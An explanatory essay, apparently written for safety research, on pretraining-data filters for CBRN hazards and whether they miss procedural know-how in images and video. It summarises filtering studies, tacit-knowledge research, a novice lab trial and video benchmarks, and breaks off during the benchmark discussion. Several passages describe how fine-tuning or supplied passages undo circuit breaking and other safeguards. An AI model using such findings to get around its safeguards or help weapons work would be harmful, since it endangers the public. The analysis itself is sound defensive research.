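# Images, diagrams and instructional video as sources of weapons-relevant procedural knowledge in AI training data

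## Why a text filter misses pictures and video

Large AI models learn from material taken mostly from the public web. A small part of that material could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and some developers try to remove it before training. The methods they have described in detail work on text, but many current models also train on photographs, scientific figures, diagrams and recorded demonstrations. Any of these can show the steps of a procedure in a form that a text filter does not examine.

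Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model receives long sequences of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error slightly. Nobody selects which facts the model should keep. Whatever helps to predict the text tends to end up in the weights, whether it comes from a bread recipe or a hazardous laboratory protocol.

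Developers can address hazardous knowledge after a model has learned it, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by screening what users type. Those measures mostly leave the knowledge in the model, and anyone who can change the weights can often undo them easily. A hazard filter instead removes material judged weapons-relevant before the model sees it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the most fully documented filter, argues that a model that never learned the dangerous material will be of little use to an attacker, even with all its refusals removed.

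A person can know a fact about a procedure without being able to carry it out. They may know, for example, that a graft between two apple trees takes only if the growing layers under the bark meet, and still ruin every graft they attempt because they hold the knife at the wrong angle or bind the joint too loosely. Written instructions often leave out this tacit knowledge of angles, pressure, timing and the look of a good cut, which people commonly pass on by drawing or showing it. A filter that handles written facts well may therefore still miss procedural knowledge in pictures and video.

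### Scoring a filter

Every filter misses some hazardous items and flags some harmless ones, and three measures describe these errors. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed items that were actually hazardous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.

When the target is rare, a filter can have low precision even if its false positive rate is also low. Suppose a developer wanted to remove all instructions for grafting fruit trees from a million documents, of which 1,000 contain them. A filter that catches 950 of these has a recall of 95%. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless documents, it removes 9,990 of them. Its precision is then 950 out of 10,940, or under 9%, although its false positive rate is only 1%. Hazardous material is rare in web data too, so a developer who wants high recall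 has to accept losing some harmless material and decide how much can be removed without hurting the model too much.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper that the blog post summarises, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text on dual-use biology and trained models from scratch with and without it. They targeted what they call proxy knowledge, which is close to the dangerous kind but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish their methods. They defined and measured it using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by subject experts, and the 24,453 scientific papers that accompany the test.

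The first of the filter's two stages is a keyword list. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, searched 15,231 of the papers for technical terms unlikely to occur in ordinary writing, then checked each term again for relevance. The researchers kept the 6,178 terms that occur often enough in the hazard-related papers relative to general biology papers. A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data, and the rest move on to the second stage. Of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining collection, about 35 million (8.42%) moved on. The search runs on ordinary processors and uses very little computing power.

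In the second stage, a small neural network classifies the documents flagged by the keyword list. It is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a text-classification model, that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers used a language model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, to cover more of the kinds of text found on the web. The classifier estimates the probability that each stretch of a document is hazardous, and the filter removes the whole document if any stretch scores above the threshold. The researchers set a very low threshold, 0.0105, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

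In this arrangement, called a cascade, a test that needs little computation selects the documents for a more demanding test, which keeps the total computation small. The complete run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. O'Brien and colleagues put the computation at 0.83% of that used to train the model. By their breakdown, this figure covers the whole pipeline, and about half of it went to writing synthetic examples with a language model. Running the classifier over the escalated documents took roughly 0.25% of the training computation.

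Both main versions of the model in the paper's experiments used the keyword list alone to filter pretraining data, discarding the 8.42% of documents it flagged, instead of the full cascade. They differed in annealing, a shorter closing phase of training on higher-quality data. The "strong" filter again discarded everything with two listed terms (9.36% of documents), while the "weak" filter sent those documents to the classifier and removed 4.96% overall.

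On labelled test documents, the keyword list reached a recall of about 98%, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another that included web pages. The recall figure should be discounted somewhat, because the terms came from the same family of papers that supplied most of the hazardous test items, and the list had already escalated the web pages in the second set, so it could hardly miss them. More important for visual material, recall was measured only on text. A procedure that appears only in a figure was not counted, so a filter could let through every such figure and still score 98%.

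The filtering did reduce the models' knowledge of the material it targeted. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One version of the WMDP-Bio test leaves out questions that models can answer by guessing from the options. On that version, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strongly filtered one about 35% and the weakly filtered one about 34%. Random guessing would score 25%. On another version, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models scored close to chance. General knowledge was almost unchanged, with the weakly filtered model scoring 44.8% on MMLU, a broad academic test, against 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

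The team also attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 305 million tokens of the papers the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model. A model protected by circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous topics, returned to the unfiltered level after little fine-tuning, and even fine-tuning on harmless text undid the protection. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, and they suspect that the real obstacle would be getting good hazardous data to train on.

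Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers and asked each one twice, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. The filter had kept particular facts out of the weights but had not affected the models' ability to read a passage and use it. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences that the team tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. If a model accepts images, users can also supply the missing information in a picture, for instance a photographed page, and there is little reason to expect a pretraining filter to work better against that.

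All of this concerns text-only models. O'Brien and colleagues list that as a limitation and leave multimodal models, which also take in images, audio or video, for future work. The gap affects resistance to fine-tuning as well as test scores, because that resistance depends on the knowledge being absent. If a multimodal model learned from figures some of what the filter had removed from the text, fine-tuning might revive that knowledge, as it does when developers have only trained a model to hide what it knows.

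### Anthropic's experiment

A few days after that paper, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). It covered all four CBRN categories and compared six ways of recognising hazardous documents, ranging from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general model, with a written description of what counts as harmful. Another method trained a "canary" model on hazardous text and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

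On a labelled test set, the prompted large model had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The large model cost too much to run over an entire pretraining collection, so the team scanned everything with the small one and tried the large one as a second check on whatever the small one flagged.

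The second check made the results worse, and models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. A language model wrote the test documents in answer to exam questions, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ from them too much for the ranking to carry over. Tests of image filters are likely to have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because results on tidy textbook diagrams would be a poor guide to how a filter handles phone photographs and shaky video.

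With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing yields 25%, so the score above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant loss at that setting. The effect is real but modest, and the model scored little above chance even before filtering. O'Brien and colleagues removed about half of the score above chance in their better case, but they used different models and a different selection of questions, so the results are only loosely comparable.

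Chen and colleagues refer throughout to scoring "documents" and do not discuss images. They also do not give the share of data that the filter removed or name any released Claude model trained with it.

### How a picture becomes training data

A picture reaches a model as numbers, and the steps in between explain why a text filter has no hold on it. Software first cuts the image into a grid of small squares, or patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for the red, green and blue value of every pixel. The model turns each list into a vector, a row of numbers of the length it works with internally:

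*z*ᵢ = *E* *x*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of pixel values for patch *i*, *E* is a table of weights that the model learns in training, and *p*ᵢ is a vector that marks the patch's position in the picture. An image encoder, itself a neural network, then mixes information between the patches, so that the vector for a patch showing a knife blade also reflects the branch it is cutting. A final conversion gives the picture vectors the same length as the word vectors, and both go into one sequence, with the 196 picture vectors between the words before the picture and the words after it. Some models instead replace each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook, which makes the picture a string of tokens much like text.

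Video adds a time dimension, which models commonly handle by sampling frames at intervals and treating each one as an image. At one frame per second, a ten-minute demonstration becomes 600 frames, or about 118,000 image vectors without compression. The model can receive the audio as separate vectors or as a transcript.

What a model learns from a picture depends partly on the words near it. In the simplest design, the model predicts only text and uses the picture to help. A photograph of a graft beside the words "cut on a long slant" teaches the model what such a cut looks like, while the same photograph captioned "Figure 3" teaches it much less. Models that also generate images learn to predict the picture itself, so a picture can change their weights even with hardly any words attached. Whether what they learn this way later appears in their written answers needs testing.

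A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* runs before any of these steps and processes only text. Its keyword stage searches for terms and its classifier takes word tokens, so neither can process pixels. The filter also misses writing inside a picture, such as the labels on a diagram, a scanned page or a filmed slide, unless someone runs character recognition first.

Visual material gets into a training collection by four main routes, and a text filter covers them unequally.

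| Route | What one training example contains | What a text filter reads | What passes unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pair | One image with its caption or alt text (the description in a web page's code for people who cannot see the image) | The caption or alt text | The image |
| Interleaved document | A web page or paper with its text passages and images in their original order | The running text and the captions | The figures, including any lettering in them |
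| Transcript | The speech of a video, written down by people or by software | All of it | Whatever the presenter shows without saying |
| Video frames with sound | Frames taken from the recording, with the audio | Nothing, unless the developer attaches a title, description or transcript | The frames and the audio |

Text filters catch images most reliably in interleaved documents. A paper on a hazardous technique usually discusses it at length, so the filter flags the text and the figures are removed with it. The filter can miss a revealing figure when the surrounding text is innocuous, or when the same figure also appears in another collection as an image-text pair with a five-word caption. Requiring two listed terms suits long documents. The pretraining documents in *Deep Ignorance* average about 1,200 tokens, but a short caption will seldom contain two technical terms, even when the image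 shows exactly what the developer wants to exclude.

A text filter can check a video's transcript, but the transcript may omit details that the video shows. A gardener filming a graft may say "bring the blade down through here, like so", and the transcript then contains neither the angle of the blade nor the name of the technique. This matters little if the developer trains on the transcript alone, because the model doesn't receive the missing details either. But if the developer also trains on the frames, the model receives the demonstration even though the filter has checked only the commentary.

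A developer could also run the images through a classifier that works on pixels, though this takes more compute per item than looking up words.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders have little information about whether any of this happens in practice. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements from several leading developers and found that some mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None gave precise details of what they had filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they evaluated the result.

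The most relevant statement about visual data is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that processes text, images and sound in a single neural network. OpenAI says the training data includes images, audio and video, from which the model learns to interpret "visual images, actions and sequences in real-world contexts". It also says it uses its Moderation API and safety classifiers to filter out data that could contribute to information hazards, including CBRN. It does not say whether those classifiers scored images directly, captions and transcripts, or only ordinary text. The card does not report how much data was removed or the classifiers' error rate.

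The card does specify that OpenAI filtered the images in its image-generation datasets for explicit content, such as graphic sexual material. OpenAI also computed fingerprints of images whose owners had opted out of training, and used them to remove every copy from the dataset. So it could find and remove images across a whole training dataset, at least for sexual content and known pictures. Recognising a hazardous procedure in a picture nobody has catalogued is harder, and the card doesn't say whether OpenAI tried. It does state a general view that most effective mitigation comes after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

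A year later, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the pretraining data for two open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered that data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Its account of the training data again omits the amount removed, the filters' error rates and their measured effect on the model. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. The gpt-oss models were trained only on text, so the reuse shows that GPT-4o's filters covered text, but not whether they also covered images. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it filters a multimodal model's training data for CBRN content even if it filters only the text.

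Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is long and otherwise detailed but says little on this point. Beam is an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. The report lists pretraining data filtering among the company's safety measures and describes it in one paragraph, as removing duplicates, filtering content "not safe for work" and scrubbing personal data. It names no CBRN filter for text or any other kind of data. Reflection AI instead tests the finished model on biological and chemical weapons tasks, and says that future filtering will include detection "for individual harms".

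## Can people learn laboratory skill by watching?

Extending a hazard filter to pictures and video takes more computation and removes more harmless material. This is worthwhile only if the visual material contains useful information that the text leaves out, and the usual candidate is tacit knowledge. If beginners can pick up laboratory skill by watching recordings, then a recording of a hazardous procedure contains information worth removing. If they learn almost nothing that way, the money would be better spent on improving the text filter.

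This section is about people, even though the filter applies to models, because a model mostly passes on what it has learned to a person who then has to do the laboratory work. What a model learns from video therefore adds to the danger only if that person can use it. Robots that learn movements directly from demonstrations are an exception.

### What a camera can record

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) describe tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". On that view, a diagram is explicit knowledge, much like a page of text. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a more cautious definition of theirs: "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". That definition includes knowledge that nobody has bothered to write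 down, which may be easy to film.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it or haven't noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Cyclists can balance without being able to state the rule for it, and hearing the rule would not help a beginner much. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Cycling through traffic is an example, because the rider has to judge what other road users expect, which differs between cities.

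Collins had earlier studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser from published designs. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that none of them got a laser working from the papers alone, and that those that succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had already built one. One problem was an electrical lead that had to be short. Early builders had kept it short without knowing that it mattered, so they did not mention it, but anyone who copied the layout of a working laser would have got it right by accident. For that detail, a good photograph might have been as useful as a visit.

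A camera is best at recording relational knowledge of this sort. A film of someone grafting an apple tree shows the order of the cuts, where the hands go and how a snug joint looks, even if the grafter mentions none of it. Somatic knowledge is partly visible in the grafter's movements, but the viewer cannot feel how hard the grafter presses or how much the wood resists. Collective knowledge, such as a sense of which departures from a protocol are harmless, hardly appears in a recording unless someone talks about it.

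Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, makes a similar distinction for AI laboratory assistants, including future ones that produce images and video. He expects them to do little to teach the muscle memory of using a pipette (the hand-held tool for measuring small volumes of liquid). He expects them to help more with undocumented tweaks to a protocol, which people can put into words, and with what he calls communal knowledge, meaning expertise scattered over several disciplines. Communal knowledge differs from Collins's collective knowledge because a model trained on texts from several disciplines can combine them without belonging to any group.

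### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

The best-known historical evidence that tacit knowledge slows weapons programmes comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb design in June 1945. The Soviet programme had some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, but took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy it and took longer than the Americans.

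Fuchs's sketch was visual, so the Soviet case suggests that a good drawing still leaves much work to do. But it is weak evidence of how much of the delay came from missing know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. Britain was also delayed, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. The need for materials, factories and money would slow any such programme. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, starts from a list of such prerequisites and calls it incomplete even before he turns to know-how.

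An American government experiment appears to point the other way, but it tested only whether people could design a nuclear weapon, not whether they could build one. The Livermore laboratory gave three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons access to unclassified material only, to see whether they could produce a credible design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how they succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi place the difficulty in the building, and note that Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that its physicists had underestimated. They also concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, so their argument is that outsiders would face difficulty and delay, not that they could not succeed.

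For biological weapons, Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), make a related argument, focusing largely on how teams and organisations retain their skills. But Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), that safety assessments overrate the barrier, because practitioners can put much of what matters into words and language models can then pass it on.

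One of OpenAI's tests lends them some support. For the safety evaluation of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI used multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. The troubleshooting questions were meant to have answers known only to people who had tried the protocol. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with doctorates, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. Anything that fits into a multiple-choice question can be written down, so at least part of what people call tacit in this debate is relational, and a text filter can in principle remove it wherever someone has written it down. The scores don't measure whether a person who knows the right answer could carry out the step.

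Even if know-how isn't the main obstacle, removing it from training data may still be worthwhile. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024), which introduced the test that both published text filters used, addresses the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These are reasons to care about hazardous knowledge in general, but they do not establish that any of it reaches people through pictures.

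The historical cases can't settle whether people can learn laboratory skill by watching, because money, materials and politics also affected each outcome. An experiment can at least hold the laboratory and materials constant.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The participants' accounts of what had helped them are relevant to video.

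The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and read-only forums. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The only laboratory training participants received was in safety. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

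Five tasks together stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first had to measure liquids accurately with a pipette. They then had to keep a line of cells alive through three rounds of transfer (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus of a kind used to carry genes into cells, and measure the amount of an RNA molecule in a sample. To limit the risk, the organisers used separate, harmless materials for each task, so that participants never joined the steps into one working process. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

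The main outcome was success in the three middle tasks, called the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. The ratio in the table is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them. Where Hong and colleagues report only ratios and differences, the percentages are calculated from those.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
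|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (*P* = 0.059), and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with language models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without. The group with language models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

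So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later added a statistical model that pools all the tasks, which puts the benefit of language models on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely interpretation is a modest benefit, but no benefit is also well within the range. Newer models might also do better, since participants had GPT-5, for example, only for about the last two weeks.

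Where people succeeded and failed matters more for the question of video. Even in the group without language models, most participants mastered pipetting and more than half mastered cell culture. Both tasks require steady hands. Cell culture also requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say cell culture went much better than they had anticipated, though their planning assumed 53% for the internet group, which is close to the result.

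In molecular cloning, 18.4% of the internet group succeeded, far below the expected 58.5%. The task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the language models often gave them the wrong ones. The group with models submitted its first request for materials sooner but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

The low rates for the later tasks partly reflect a lack of time. Participants chose which tasks to work on, nobody could start on virus production before growing cells successfully, and the RNA task opened only at session 23. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that manual skills are easy to learn and planning is hard. Still, they don't fit the view that manual skill is the barrier that keeps novices out, at least when novices have a well-equipped laboratory and about 150 hours to practise.

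#### What participants said about YouTube

In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey things like sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than text does. That is plausible, but the survey alone is weak evidence for it.

The internet group had no language models during sessions, so its answers can't be used to compare YouTube with language models. In the other group, YouTube was compared with each model separately. Someone who relied on several models may have credited only one, and the models together could have helped more than YouTube did. That group used language models more than any single website.

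The trial compares people who had language models with people who did not, and both groups had YouTube, so it does not measure what video adds. To measure that, an experiment would have to give two groups the same laboratory, practice time and written instructions, and let only one group watch demonstrations.

The most direct evidence in the data is a correlation between searching YouTube more often and being somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.45 for each standard deviation of extra searching (95% interval 0.96 to 2.18, *P* = 0.074). The odds ratio was higher in the internet group (1.62) than in the group with language models (1.08). That difference is well within chance, so it is only weak evidence that the models replaced part of what YouTube offered. Keen participants probably searched more and practised harder, which would produce the overall correlation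 even if the videos taught them nothing.

### Confidence after watching

People are poor judges of what they have learned from a video. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested this in six experiments with 2,225 participants. (Ed O'Brien, a psychologist, is not the O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance*.) In a separate survey of 500 people, 72% thought watching was the most effective way to get help with a new skill, ahead of reading or listening to instructions.

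In the first experiment, people estimated their chances of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Those who had watched a video of the trick 20 times rated their chances at 3.91 on a seven-point scale, against 3.12 for those who had watched it once. Spending the same extra time reading instructions made no significant difference to the ratings (3.14 against 3.01).

Three more experiments compared predictions with results. In the dart experiment, one group predicted a score and another group threw. In the other two, the same people made the predictions and did the task. Each person had one attempt and no practice. In the tracing game, people copied a shape on a track pad while the cursor moved in the opposite direction to their finger.

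| Task and scale | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk dance step (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0 to 100% match) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Extra viewings significantly raised predictions every time but never significantly improved performance. The confidence intervals allow for a real gain of up to about 5 points at darts and 7 in the tracing game, so the experiments rule out a large improvement.

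Everyone in Kardas and O'Brien's experiments watched the clip at least once, so the results show the value of 19 further viewings of the same few seconds and do not show that video teaches nothing. If viewers learn most of what a clip has to offer the first time, these results are to be expected. The clips also had no commentary, and darts and dancing depend heavily on bodily control, whereas much laboratory work consists of doing fairly simple movements in the right order with the right materials. The results also leave open whether people who have watched a lot learn faster once they start to practise. The novices in the trial were in that situation, with a video on the screen and the equipment in front of them.

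The last experiment makes it harder to dismiss the YouTube ratings as just overconfidence. After watching a clip of bowling-pin juggling 20 times, people rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and their ratings fell from 3.06 to 2.23. Ratings hardly changed among people who instead wrote out an explanation of the technique or read the pins' weight and dimensions. Briefly handling the pins was enough to correct part of the overconfidence. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had spent eight weeks on the real task before they filled in the exit survey, so they had at least had the chance to find out which videos worked. Their view is still only an opinion, but it deserves more weight than that of someone who has only watched.

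### Setup, sequence and feel

The evidence supports dividing laboratory skill into parts that people can plausibly learn from a recording and parts they can learn only by doing the work, though that support is uneven.

Setup is the most straightforward thing to learn by watching. A few seconds of video can show a beginner who has never seen a piece of equipment what it looks like, which way up it goes and what stands next to it. Written instructions need a long description to convey this, and authors often leave it out, as the laser builders did with their short lead. No experiment described here measures setup separately, but it requires no bodily skill, and a photograph may do nearly as well as a video.

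Video also shows the order of steps, including pauses and overlaps that a numbered protocol tends to obscure. Kardas and O'Brien found that watching the tablecloth trick many times made people feel more skilled when they could see the performer's hands. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers cropped out the performer and left only the table and the successful result. They conclude that viewers follow the steps. However, they measured how much people thought they had learned and did not test whether viewers could list the steps correctly afterwards, so the claim that video teaches sequence rests mainly on common sense.

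A recording can also show what a good result looks like, which matters a great deal in work judged by eye, such as checking that a cell culture is healthy or a graft is well matched. A polished demonstration shows only success, so a beginner whose own attempt looks slightly off cannot tell from it whether the attempt has failed or how to correct it. Footage of mistakes and their correction is probably more useful, and Kardas and O'Brien suggest that watching unskilled people might also give viewers a more realistic view of the task.

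Pressure, grip and timing need practice, and pipetting is a simple example. So few people met the standard at first that on the second day the trial's organisers loosened the rule for moving on to other tasks. Those who succeeded typically needed eight attempts in the internet group and five in the group with language models. Half of all participants in the internet group had succeeded within about three days, and half of those in the language-model group within about two. A film could not have replaced this practice, but the practice did not take long. The need for it stops only people who lack a laboratory or patience, and delays everyone else.

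Practice works much better with feedback, and a recording can't respond to the viewer's own attempt, but a model that accepts images might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts under Yoshua Bengio, says that AI systems can already give tailored advice in real time by video and audio, and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. If so, visual training data could matter even where watching teaches people little. A model trained on footage of many good and bad results might recognise a fault in a photograph of the user's work and explain it in words, even if the user never sees that footage.

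There was little sign in the trial that uploading images to language models helped participants in 2025. About 60% of the participants with language models uploaded images for analysis, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). The count excludes images sent to Claude, whose logs did not include files, and participants may have uploaded more images when their work was going badly. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model that interprets images better could do.

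A developer with a limited budget therefore has most reason to filter out recordings and photographs that show equipment in place, steps in order and results at close range, especially where somebody corrects a mistake. Footage that is useful mainly for showing skilled hand movements matters less, because a viewer would still have to practise them.

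## What AI models take from recorded laboratory work

The novices in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, but a video that helps a person may not help a model. A model given a recording of someone grafting an apple tree might recognise the knife and the cut, and might also work out why the grafter binds the joint straight away. A further ability, and the one most relevant to misuse, is conveying the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it. Researchers have tested all three abilities on laboratory footage, with quite uneven results.

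### Recognising tools, actions and changes

*ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models with 7,800 questions about 390 filmed experiments, 30 from each of 13 disciplines. The films come from the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* (JoVE), which publishes laboratory protocols as narrated videos with accompanying papers. Clips of about eight seconds test whether a model can pick out the right material, tool, quantity or action. For clips of about 48 seconds, the model must put steps in order, list the ones that appear, spot a missing one or predict the next. After a whole video of about eight minutes, it fills in blanks in statements about the findings and their significance.

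Xu and colleagues tried to make the models rely on what the videos showed. They excluded clues from the narration that would give away the answers, and chose wrong answers that were plausible for the scene. They also cut closing slides and results figures from some videos, because a model could have read the conclusions off the screen.

The models recognised objects well in broad terms and could reason about short stretches of work. They had trouble telling similar tools apart when they were partly hidden, tracking quantities and states from one step to the next, and connecting the procedure to its scientific result.

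Newer models still track changes in video poorly. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) tests this on general footage, including YouTube clips and computer-rendered scenes. People scored 90.5 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4, compared with 37.8 for guessing based on how common each answer is. This matters for procedural knowledge because the right next step usually depends on the state left by the previous one.

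Models are also worse than experts at judging how well someone performs a task. *ExAct* tests this with five-option questions about videos of physical skills such as cooking, bike repair and dance. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% correctly, compared with 82% for human experts. None of the activities is laboratory work, but a model coaching a beginner in a laboratory would need a similar ability to judge technique.

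Training on laboratory footage seems to improve recognition. In *Activity recognition in scientific experimentation using multimodal visual encoding*, Gabrieli, Espejo Morales and colleagues at IBM (2024) studied chemistry experiments filmed from the researcher's viewpoint, aiming to caption the work as it happens. Such captions could record what a researcher actually did, including improvised steps missing from the written protocol. In a conference abstract of the same title, Toniato, Graziani and colleagues (2024) report that the most accurate systems were ones they had trained for the task, which outperformed two general video-language models, Video-LLaVA and X-CLIP. Both general models are now old, so the advantage may have shrunk.

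### Reasoning about an experiment

*SciVideoBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 harder questions about 241 JoVE videos from physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. Each question has ten options, so guessing yields 10% accuracy. In 370 of them, the model has to identify the principle behind an operation. Another 385 are about what would happen if a step went wrong or someone changed it, and 245 require a calculation from numbers in the video.

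| Answered by | Input | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | Closed book | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | Question text only | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | Video without sound | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question text only | 18.9% |
| InternVL-3-78B-Instruct | Video without sound | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Video without sound | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Video with sound | 67.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far higher than the students, but the comparison is weak. Only three students from each discipline took part, and the questions covered more than 25 specialised subjects. The students' average was below that of a language model that was not given the videos, so the test evidently depends heavily on specialist knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the first drafts of the questions, which may have given it an advantage over other models.

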